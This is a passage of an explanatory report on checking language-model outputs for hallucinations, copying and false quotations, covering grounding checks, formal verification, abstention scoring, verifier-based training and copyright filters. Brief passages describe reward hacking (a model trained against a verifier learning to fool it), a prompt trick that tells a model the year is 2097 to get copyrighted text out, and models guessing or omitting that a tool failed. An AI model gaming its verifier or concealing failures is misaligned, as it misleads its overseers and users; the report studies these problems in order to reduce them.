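A grounding check can catch errors that a search for matching words would miss. In one of AWS's banking examples, the answer gives 23.99% as a credit card's transaction charge. That number appears in the source, but as the charge for paying the bill late.

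The errors that produced lawsuits may be harder to catch. AWS evaluates all the sources in a request together. In the Bing case, a check that pooled the sources on both men could find support for each half of the summary and miss that the halves concern different people. Grybniak's complaint is about who made a claim, and Google's check lets a developer attach an author to each reference text. If Wikipedia is the author of a text about Toronto, an answer that attributes the statement to Ontario's government scores lower than one that attributes it to Wikipedia. This might help to separate what the SEC alleged from what the court found, although Google doesn't report how far the score falls when only the attribution is wrong.

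Microsoft lets developers choose between a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that explains it. As the interest-rate example showed, its correction feature is only as accurate as the documents it checks against. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft emphasised that the feature doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy.

### Deleting what the sources don't support

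In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that deletes unsupported statements before it composes the final answer. A language model first drafts an answer from five retrieved passages and cites a passage for each statement. An entailment model then checks whether each statement follows from the passages it cites, and the system discards any that don't. Next, the language model extracts useful information from each passage separately, and this information has to pass the same test. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements into a readable answer.

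Qian and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 948 ambiguous factual questions with and without the entailment test. Citation F1, which measures whether statements have citations that support them, was 68.9 without the test and 77.7 with it. The answers were hardly more complete, as the share of expected facts they contained rose only from 41.59% to 41.63%.

The correctness score counts the expected facts in an answer and subtracts nothing for false ones, so removing a false claim wouldn't raise it. Automatic citation scores usually come from an entailment model, so they may favour a system that has already used one as a filter.

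With Llama 3, VeriCite did worse than ordinary retrieval on questions that ask how or why something happens. Its answers contained 10.6% of the expected claims, compared with 12.8% for ordinary retrieval. It also did worse on one set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, scoring 8.4% against 12.2%. Qian and colleagues suspect the cause is the step that examines each passage alone. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, you need both to work out where the film's director was born.

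Another weakness is that the language model rewrites the answer after the last entailment test. Its instructions are to keep the meaning unchanged, but nothing checks whether it did.

Qian and colleagues also compared verifiers on 200 of the questions. Citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama 3 checked its own statements, much as NVIDIA's self-check allows, and 80.1 with an entailment model of about the same size. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.2 and cost far more to run. This supports the claim that a modest specialised model can do the checking, at least when the statements are short and the evidence is already supplied.

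### Rules that a machine can check

The verifiers described so far are all models, and they can misjudge whether a document supports a claim. Some documents contain rules precise enough for a program to apply by logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that applies such rules. The developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into variables and formal rules. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so someone who knows the handbook but not formal logic can review the rules.

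AWS uses parental leave as an example. The rule is that an employee who works full time and has more than 12 months of service is eligible. A user who works full time and has been there for 18 months asks about leave, and the chatbot answers yes. Language models first translate the exchange into logic:

- isFullTime = true
- tenureMonths = 18
- eligibleForParentalLeave = true

The first two lines are premises and the third is the claim. A program called a solver tests whether the claim could be false while the rule and the premises are all true. It couldn't, so the claim is valid. If the rules contradict the claim, the result is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false depending on something unstated, the result is "satisfiable".

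The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the result depends on exactly what the rule states. If the user has worked there for only 6 months and the chatbot still answers yes, the solver returns "satisfiable" rather than "invalid", because the rule covers only people with more than 12 months of service. Anyone who reads such a rule in a handbook will assume that newer staff don't qualify, but the solver can't apply that assumption unless somebody writes it as another rule. AWS suggests responding to a "satisfiable" result by adding the missing conditions, asking the user for details or releasing the answer with a caveat, though the last option still sends the user the wrong answer.

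AWS acknowledges that translating the user's words may also introduce errors, because language models perform this step. If the description of the service variable is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months. AWS therefore has several models translate the text independently and measures how many agree. A developer who requires more agreement gets fewer wrong translations but more results marked ambiguous. This check can catch a mistake by one model, but not a misreading that all the models share.

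The check also ignores anything its variables don't cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the check may find the claim valid. The service works only in US English, can't check an answer as it streams, and reports its findings without blocking anything, so the developer must write code to act on them.

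AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. This is a best-case figure for recognizing correct answers, and it doesn't measure how many wrong answers would reach a company's staff.

### Proofs, and what they prove

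Computer-checked proofs offer the firmest guarantee. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal argument, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it. Writing such proofs used to be the obstacle. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

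That obstacle is shrinking quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A month earlier, Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it.

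Someone has to read the statement being proved to make sure it is the right one, but nobody has to read the 13 million lines that prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in a sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The statements about software are longer and narrower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs won't crash, misuse memory or fail their own built-in tests, but an image-processing library could still return the wrong picture.

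For a staff handbook, someone has to read the whole set of translated rules, and that person usually isn't a logician. Language models are getting good at this kind of translation, at least for programs. A summary on ScienceToStartup describes a May 2026 test in which Claude turned descriptions of programs into formal specifications. The researchers judged 98.8% of the specifications arguably valid. The benchmark's stricter scoring accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was correct. The rest of the benchmark seems to contain translation mistakes made by the people who wrote it.

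A correct translation and a valid proof may still leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely draw conclusions that go beyond what a sentence logically implies. For instance, if a shop accepts returns of all its shoes, the answer that it accepts returns of some of its shoes would pass a solver's check, but a customer who read "some" would suppose that others were excluded. Chan and colleagues propose using language models, which tend to draw the same inferences as people, to look for misleading conclusions among those that pass the logical check.

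If the public agency in the invented example ran its own chatbot, it could check two of the five claims this way. Its personnel file shows the year the director was appointed, and a program can calculate from its complaints database whether complaints fell 12%, though not whether a study found that they did. Checking the quotation would require the newspaper's archive. There is no formal rule for checking the claim that the director is the most effective the agency has had, and AWS itself says automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgment.

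## The view that abstention, visible evidence and training do more than a filter

An output check can delete a false claim about the agency's director, but the model may repeat the claim later because the check doesn't change the model. Readers also can't see how certain an answer is, since with a threshold of 0.7, an answer that scores 0.71 looks the same as one that scores 0.99. Some researchers would rather change the model and what readers see, by rewarding models for admitting ignorance, making errors in answers easier for readers to spot, or using a verifier's verdicts to train the model instead of blocking its answers.

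### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

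by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average. The model does better to say that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks that developers compete on to use this scoring. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't help much while hundreds of other benchmarks still reward guessing. They also want each question to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, they argue, developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be.

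The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions. The test sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. In the plain-language version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on it. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. An ordinary leaderboard, which ranks models by correct answers alone, would put o4-mini slightly ahead. If one point were added for each correct answer and subtracted for each incorrect one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

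That is a big reduction in false statements for a two-point loss in accuracy, and it required no outside checking program. But gpt-5-thinking-mini still often misjudged what it knew, and was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer (26 out of 48). It should do better on everyday questions, since SimpleQA is hard.

A developer can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" when training on questions with checkable answers. The size of the reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

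When asked about the director of the public agency, a cautious model might give the year of appointment and leave out the quotation. This would protect the director just as well as a filter would, and the user would still get an answer.

### How far the autumn 2026 models have come

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are hard to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra's figure in the announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the accompanying technical document barely describes the test and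 omits even the number of questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates don't apply to normal use.

Another test in the document resembles the Walters case, in which ChatGPT summarised a legal complaint it couldn't open. The test gives the model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message doesn't say that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. It is probably easier for a model to report that a source is unavailable than to judge its own memory, because it gets an error message when a tool fails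 but no similar signal when it misremembers a date.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that tests models, reported a less favorable result. Astra's hallucination rate on the company's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. This means that when Astra didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining or admitting that it didn't know.

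A model that knows more is not necessarily better at holding back wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that on the same benchmark Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but only fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues explain how this can happen. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

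People who favour filters reply that a trained model still makes mistakes, and these figures support them. They can also object that a single threshold treats a wrong film date the same as a false accusation of fraud. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but think this is impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. The developer of a particular chatbot knows both, and can make an output check require stronger evidence for accusations than for film dates.

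### Answers that readers can judge

If some errors will get through anyway, the reader might catch them, provided that the answer gives the reader something to go on. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether the explanations that models write help with this. A rater sees a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is right. A rater also judges the answer with the model's explanation attached. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the explanation was right. Zhu and colleagues take the share of correct verdicts in each group once the explanation is available, and average the four shares:

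v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Wrong answers go in v_FP if the rater at first accepted them and in v_TN if the rater rejected them. Right answers go in v_FN if the rater at first rejected them and in v_TP if the rater accepted them. The equal weights stop a lazy rater from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything will also be right 90% of the time, but will get a v_bal of only 0.5, the same as guessing.

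Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test each judged eight maths answers without explanations and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, too few to show that explanations do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The result may not carry over to somebody reading about an unfamiliar public official, who can't work out the facts the way these students could work out the maths.

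For the larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. The raters' verdicts on explained answers agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiments covered seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, and the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest v_bal scores. The decline was mostly on wrong answers. Before one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, was trained to write the kind of answer people prefer, its explanations on a set of school maths problems led the raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After that training, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues.

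Improving the presentation didn't reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the scores on school maths problems. Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound unsure, which is close to what supporters of abstention want. The gain was typically below 0.02, and making every answer sound unsure worked at least as well as rewriting only the doubtful ones. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, which is also a problem for abstention because it depends on identifying those answers.

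Adding information did help. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08, but didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, Zhu and colleagues split the explanation into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each claim correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. On one set of questions, this raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.625 to 0.711. The smallest gain for any model was 0.026.

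This method is effectively an output check, because a verifier must examine the claims before the reader sees them. The verifier's mistakes would mislead readers much as a filter's would. Unlike a filter, the method shows readers the doubtful claim with a label and lets them decide what to do about it. The experiment therefore supports showing readers the verifier's findings, but gives little reason to do without a verifier.

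The earlier user studies that Zhu and colleagues summarise are also discouraging. Several found that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it is right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that explanations can raise confidence in wrong answers even when they add no information. When other researchers tried to make people think before accepting an answer, people relied on the AI less but got no better at telling when to rely on it. A general warning under every answer might well have the same effect.

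There is little evidence for a common reply from people who favour filters, that readers rarely open the sources anyway. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure this, since their raters had no sources to open, and Volokh only predicts that an employer would decide based on the chatbot's first answer. The Wolf River lawsuit provides one supporting anecdote, in which customers cancelled their contracts although the sources beside Google's claim allegedly didn't support it. Frederick Riehl is a counterexample because he caught ChatGPT's error by reading the legal complaint, but he was checking a story and already had the document.

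### Turning the verifier into a teacher

A developer with a good verifier can also use it during training. The model writes answers, the verifier scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvidenceRL* that this kind of training can change how a model reasons, which filtering afterwards can't do. They tried it on heart diagnoses from intensive-care records and on US bar exam questions.

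For each case the model writes a group of answers, and a program computes a reward for each:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

Format is 1 if the answer has the required machine-readable structure and 0 if it doesn't. For diagnoses, correctness is the share of the model's diagnoses that closely match those in the hospital's records. For the bar exam, it measures whether the model picked the right option.

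The grounding score comes from an entailment model trained on medical text. It compares the language model's reasoning with one section of the patient's record at a time, such as a physical exam or a scan report, because comparing it with the whole record at once would bury the relevant passage. Each section is always accompanied by the patient's main complaint and recent history. For each section, the entailment model estimates the probability that the text entails the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it, and the second is subtracted from the first. The program keeps the result furthest from zero and rescales it to between 0 and 1. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that scored above their group's average.

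A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best results on 1,000 new heart cases. Its F1 score for finding the right diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The table divides its diagnoses by whether they were right and whether the entailment model found support for the reasoning. The fourth row's share is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Diagnosis | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
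| Right, evidence supports it | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| Right, evidence contradicts it | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong, evidence contradicts it | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Wrong, evidence supports it | 33.9% | 24.0% |
| Right or wrong, evidence is weak | 16.5% | 8.6% |

Tamo and colleagues report a nearly fivefold drop in hallucination because they count only the third row. About 30% of the diagnoses were still wrong after training, and the entailment model rated roughly four in five of those as supported, so a filter that used the same model would release them. Some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous record, since the same symptoms can fit several diseases.

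Other models gained less. Gemma 3 12B's F1 rose only from 46.5 to 49.3. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the bar exam rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. However, the share of its answers that were both right and supported more than doubled, from 18.8% to 41.0%.

The grounding reward seems to matter more than showing the model good examples. When Tamo and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to imitate well-argued diagnoses, its average grounding score fell from 37.1 to 1.2. It had apparently learned to cite evidence without learning to judge whether it supported the diagnosis. But Llama 3.2 3B's F1 was three points lower with the grounding reward than the 57.5 it reached when trained for format and correctness alone.

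The most serious objection to this method is that the model may learn to produce whatever the verifier scores highly, even if it is inaccurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if a reward favours confident, detailed text over accurate text, a model will learn to produce detailed fabrications, and that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment, but Tamo and colleagues ran a relevant one. They scored their trained models again with a second entailment model that was not used in training. The share of diagnoses that were correct and supported had risen by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, when measured with the training verifier, and by 1 to 16 points when measured with the second. Hallucinations had fallen by up to 13 points on the first measure and by at most 1.8 on the second.

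Every model improved according to both verifiers, so the training taught more than the first verifier's quirks. Tamo and colleagues think the second verifier showed smaller gains because it had no medical training. That may be right, but we would also expect smaller gains if the models had partly learned the first verifier's mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A developer who trains a model with one verifier should at least filter with another, because the first will be weakest at catching the errors that training taught the model to get past it.

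Tamo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the evidence is reliable, and that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

### Checking from memory

Training can require a very large number of verdicts, so a verifier that needs little compute is valuable. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that looks nothing up, and suggests using it as a training reward. The method, INTRA, gives a claim to a language model and reads the numbers the model computes while processing it. A small classifier on each of the model's middle layers estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and a formula combines the estimates into one score. The claim can come from a person or from a different model.

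This does more than ask a model whether it stands by its answer. Earlier research cited by Vazhentsev and colleagues suggests that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong.

Across nine sets of claims and three small models, INTRA had an average ROC AUC of 0.733, where guessing would score 0.5. A checker that used the same models but gave them five Google search snippets per claim scored 0.775 and took about twenty times as much computing time. On one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, both methods scored 0.777. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.840 without search. A model with more stored knowledge can therefore outperform a search-assisted model with less, at least on claims about well-documented subjects.

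INTRA works unevenly across languages. Vazhentsev and colleagues had enough data to compare five languages, and INTRA was the best method only for Georgian, where it scored 0.64. No method they compared scored above 0.59 for Portuguese.

A checker with no outside source is fast, but it has no information about events after its training or documents that were never public. If its training text repeated a falsehood, it may score the falsehood as true. Its score also comes without a source that a reader could open, or that a person falsely accused of a crime could use to show the developer what went wrong. If the newspaper printed the director's words last week, someone has to search the newspaper to tell the real quotation from an invented one, because a checker working from memory has no basis for scoring one above the other.

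## Checking by lookup: copied text, quotations and citations

Searching a newspaper for the director's words is a lookup. Much of the work on fast lookups aims to stop models from copying other people's text, so a lot of the evidence comes from copyright disputes. The same technique can check quotations and citations.

### Building and searching an index

A program reads the archive once in advance and builds an index, so it doesn't have to reread the whole archive for every answer. It first removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Then it moves along the text one character at a time and records every sequence of, say, 25 characters, with the document and position where it occurs. To check an answer, the program processes it the same way and looks up each sequence in the index.

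One 25-character hit means little, because it covers only four or five words. But when neighbouring sequences produce hits, the program joins them into a longer match. Each further hit adds one character, so 26 hits in a row make a match of 50 characters.

Storing every sequence with its location takes a lot of space. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, saves space by recording only whether a sequence is in the corpus. It starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. For each sequence in the corpus, k hash functions (rules that turn a text into a random-looking number, always the same one for the same text) each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, the program works out its k positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the corpus. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other sequences may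 have set those bits.

The chance of such a coincidence is easy to estimate. After the program has added n sequences, it has set a bit kn times, and the probability that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A sequence that isn't in the corpus produces a false hit only if all k of its bits are 1, so

false-positive rate = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per sequence and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. Each bit therefore has a 50.3% chance of being 1, and the chance that all seven bits checked are 1 is 0.503^7, or about 0.8%. A billion sequences fit into 1.25 gigabytes, while the sequences themselves would take up 25 gigabytes.

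An answer of 1,000 characters contains 976 sequences, so about eight of them would produce false hits. These hardly matter if the developer acts only on long matches, because a false match of 50 characters would need 26 false hits in a row, and the odds of that are about 1 in 10^54. A Bloom filter never misses a sequence that is in the corpus. The drawback of its smaller size is that it doesn't record which document a match came from.

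### Copilot's filter

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, runs a lookup on the code that its assistant Copilot suggests as a programmer types. According to GitHub's documentation, the lookup takes a suggestion with the code around it, about 150 characters, and compares it with an index of all public code on the site. GitHub's announcement of the feature's private beta gives a time budget of 10 to 20 milliseconds, a fraction of the time HaluGate needs.

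The programmer can block matching suggestions or see them with a list of where the code appears and which licences apply. The lookup finds matches in less than 1% of suggestions, a figure that excludes any copied code it misses. Matches are much more common in an empty or nearly empty file, where the model has little context to adapt its suggestion to.

The lookup will miss some copied code because its index excludes private code and anything stored outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so it also lacks the newest public code and may still contain code that its owner has deleted. A match can also be hard to interpret, because it doesn't show who wrote the code first. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or even hundreds of projects, sometimes under conflicting licences.

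### Finding copied passages and rewriting them

Discarding a long answer because of one copied sentence is more wasteful than discarding a code suggestion. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose BloomScrub, a system that rewrites the copied passages instead. A Bloom filter of 25-character sequences finds every passage in the answer that also occurs in the protected corpus. If the longest is over a set limit, a language model receives the answer with a list of the copied passages and rewrites it. The system checks each new version and repeats the process until no copied passage is over the limit or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. If a passage is still too long after the last attempt, the system can refuse to answer.

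To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and another on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave each model the opening of an article and had the model continue it. Without protection, around 20% of the continuations contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters. With BloomScrub, the figure was 0.0% for the *Times* and 0.1% for CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

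Passages of more than 50 characters were harder to remove, and remained in 10.9% of the *Times* continuations and 5.6% of the others. Refusing to answer in these cases brought both figures to zero, which implies that the system declined roughly one *Times* request in nine. Zhang and colleagues call this result "certified" because a Bloom filter never misses a sequence it contains, but the guarantee covers only works that someone has added to the filter.

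Simpler methods did worse than BloomScrub, which cut the longest overlap with a *Times* article from 542 characters to 54. Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text left the longest overlap at 542 characters. MemFree, which prevents the model from choosing any word that would complete a sequence in the corpus, reduced it to 73, but often changed only a word or two of a copied sentence.

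Some of the passages BloomScrub couldn't remove were harmless. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, and there is no good way to reword it. With a 50-character limit and refusal switched on, the system would withhold an answer just because it named the church.

Rewriting may also make an answer less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate how well the continuations avoided invented information, on a five-point scale where higher is better. After rewriting, the average fell from 2.3 to 2.1 for the *Times* and from 2.9 to 2.5 for the other set. They consider quality preserved, and the models still answered factual questions about the articles almost exactly as well as before. But BloomScrub doesn't check the facts in the rewritten text, so a developer who wants to prevent both copying and falsehoods should check them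 after the rewriting. Exact matching also fails to detect close paraphrase.

### Is copying easy to fix?

In early 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* that AI companies could easily stop their products from reproducing copyrighted text. The *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI, with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Narayanan and Kapoor compare three remedies. The first is a written instruction to the model, which a user can get around, for instance by saying that the year is 2097 and the copyright has expired. The second, training the model to refuse, is more reliable, but the memorised text is still in the model, and a clever prompt may bring it out.

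They considered a separate filter much more robust. While the model writes, the filter would look up the text in a web search index and, if it found protected material, replace the answer with a note explaining why. They argued that OpenAI could do this easily because of its partnership with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In a footnote, they added that the filter would have to recognise reworded text with the same substance. They thought this problem was solvable but expected others to disagree.

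Narayanan and Kapoor thought the real harm came from training on people's work without paying for it, which a filter would not stop. They expected that if the *Times* won only on copied output, companies would add filters and keep training on unpaid work.

A commenter on the post, evidently the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that it generalised from the easiest cases. Marcus had written about image generators that reproduce copyrighted characters. The commenter pointed out that everyone recognises Mario, but hardly anyone would recognise a particular wildlife photographer's picture of an otter, and a filter might not either.

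This objection is stronger for images than for text. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about images was that ChatGPT could recognise famous characters, which depends on how famous they are. Exact text lookup can find a line from an obscure poem as easily as one from a hit song if the poem is in the index, though obscure works are probably more likely to be missing. Copilot and BloomScrub support Narayanan and Kapoor on word-for-word copying, but not on their footnote.

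### Anthropic's filter in court

Two copyright cases against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, show that a filter can matter a lot legally, though the courts have hardly tested one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train its models. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that the training was fair use, meaning that copyright law allows it without permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

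Alsup assumed for the ruling that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". Alsup compared this to the limits on how much of a book Google Books displays to any one person. The US Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, mentions the software when explaining why the court found the training transformative, a finding that helped Anthropic's defence.

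The authors never claimed that Claude had shown anyone a copy of their books, so neither side had a reason to test whether the filter works, and Alsup made no finding on it. He wrote that the authors could bring a different case if copied passages ever reached users. He also left open whether Anthropic had copied any books to build the filter, because neither side had raised the question.

The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* sued in October 2023 over 500 songs, alleging that Claude recited the lyrics on request. Anthropic's chief science officer told the court in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (2024) that the company had built filters for those songs. As he understood it, the publishers hadn't pointed to any infringing answers since the company strengthened its safeguards.

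Anthropic and the publishers settled this part of the publishers' request for an injunction. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) commits Anthropic to keep its filters on prompts and answers and to apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through the filters, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state that it won't. Volokh wants a similar duty to apply after complaints about false accusations.

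The publishers and Anthropic couldn't agree on training data. The publishers also wanted Anthropic to keep all their lyrics out of future training, not only those of the 500 songs. They claimed to own millions of works, and their list kept changing. Kaplan called excluding all of these "virtually impossible", even if the publishers supplied the exact lyrics, which he understood they had refused to do. Judge Eumi Lee denied the request in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers couldn't explain how many songs it covered. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Lee was also concerned about its "seemingly ever-expanding scope".

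A changing list is less of a problem for an output filter. Kaplan's difficulty was that a developer has to assemble the training text before training starts, so each new version of the list could mean starting again. A developer can add a song to a filter at any time without changing the model. Removing a song, perhaps because the publisher has licensed it, is harder with a basic Bloom filter, because other sequences share the song's bits and the developer has to rebuild the filter. In either case, somebody has to supply the lyrics, because the filter can only match text it has been given.

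The dispute over Claude's output has since resumed. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises the publishers' claim that Claude produced their lyrics, distorted versions of them and AI-written substitutes, and that Anthropic added copyright safeguards only after the lawsuit. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had safeguards long before the lawsuit and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the answers in question.

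Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026, but did not rule. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes her frustration at a hearing where she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. The categories also matter for judging a filter, because exact lookup can catch a recited lyric and perhaps parts of a distorted one, but it would miss a new song that competes with the original without repeating its words.

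### Quotations reverse the verdict

Volokh's proposed test of quotations could use the same kind of index as a copyright filter, but it would flag text that has no match, whereas the filter flags text that does. The same errors would therefore have different consequences.

| Result of the lookup | Check for copying | Check of a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| The words are in the corpus | Block or rewrite them | Let them through |
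| The words are not in the corpus | Let them through | Flag them |
| False hit | Harmless text blocked | Invented quotation released |
| Source missing from the corpus | Copied text released | Real quotation flagged |

A Bloom filter's guarantee is therefore less useful for quotations. The filter never misses a sequence in the corpus, so it won't flag a real quotation that the corpus contains, but it can fail to flag an invented one. This is very unlikely for long quotations, as the arithmetic above shows, and a bigger problem for short ones. If the answer says the agency's director told a newspaper "we take this very seriously", any large archive will contain those words because many other people have used them.

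The program therefore needs an index that records where words appear. It has to find the quoted words in the newspaper the answer names, then confirm that the article attributes them to the director and not to one of the director's critics. The second step takes more than lookup, because the program has to read the passage to work out who is speaking.

Exact matching can also fail when a quotation has been edited in ordinary ways, such as shortening it with an ellipsis, inserting a name in square brackets or translating it from another language. A program can allow for ellipses by searching for the pieces separately, but it may then accept a quotation whose missing words reverse the meaning. If the director's words were "The new complaints system has not been a success for the families we serve," an answer could quote them as "The new complaints system has … been a success for the families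 we serve," and both pieces would match.

### Checking that a citation exists

Citations are easier to look up than quotations because academic papers have titles, authors and identifiers. One common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that leads to a particular publication. PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, also gives each paper its own number. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much such a lookup could catch.

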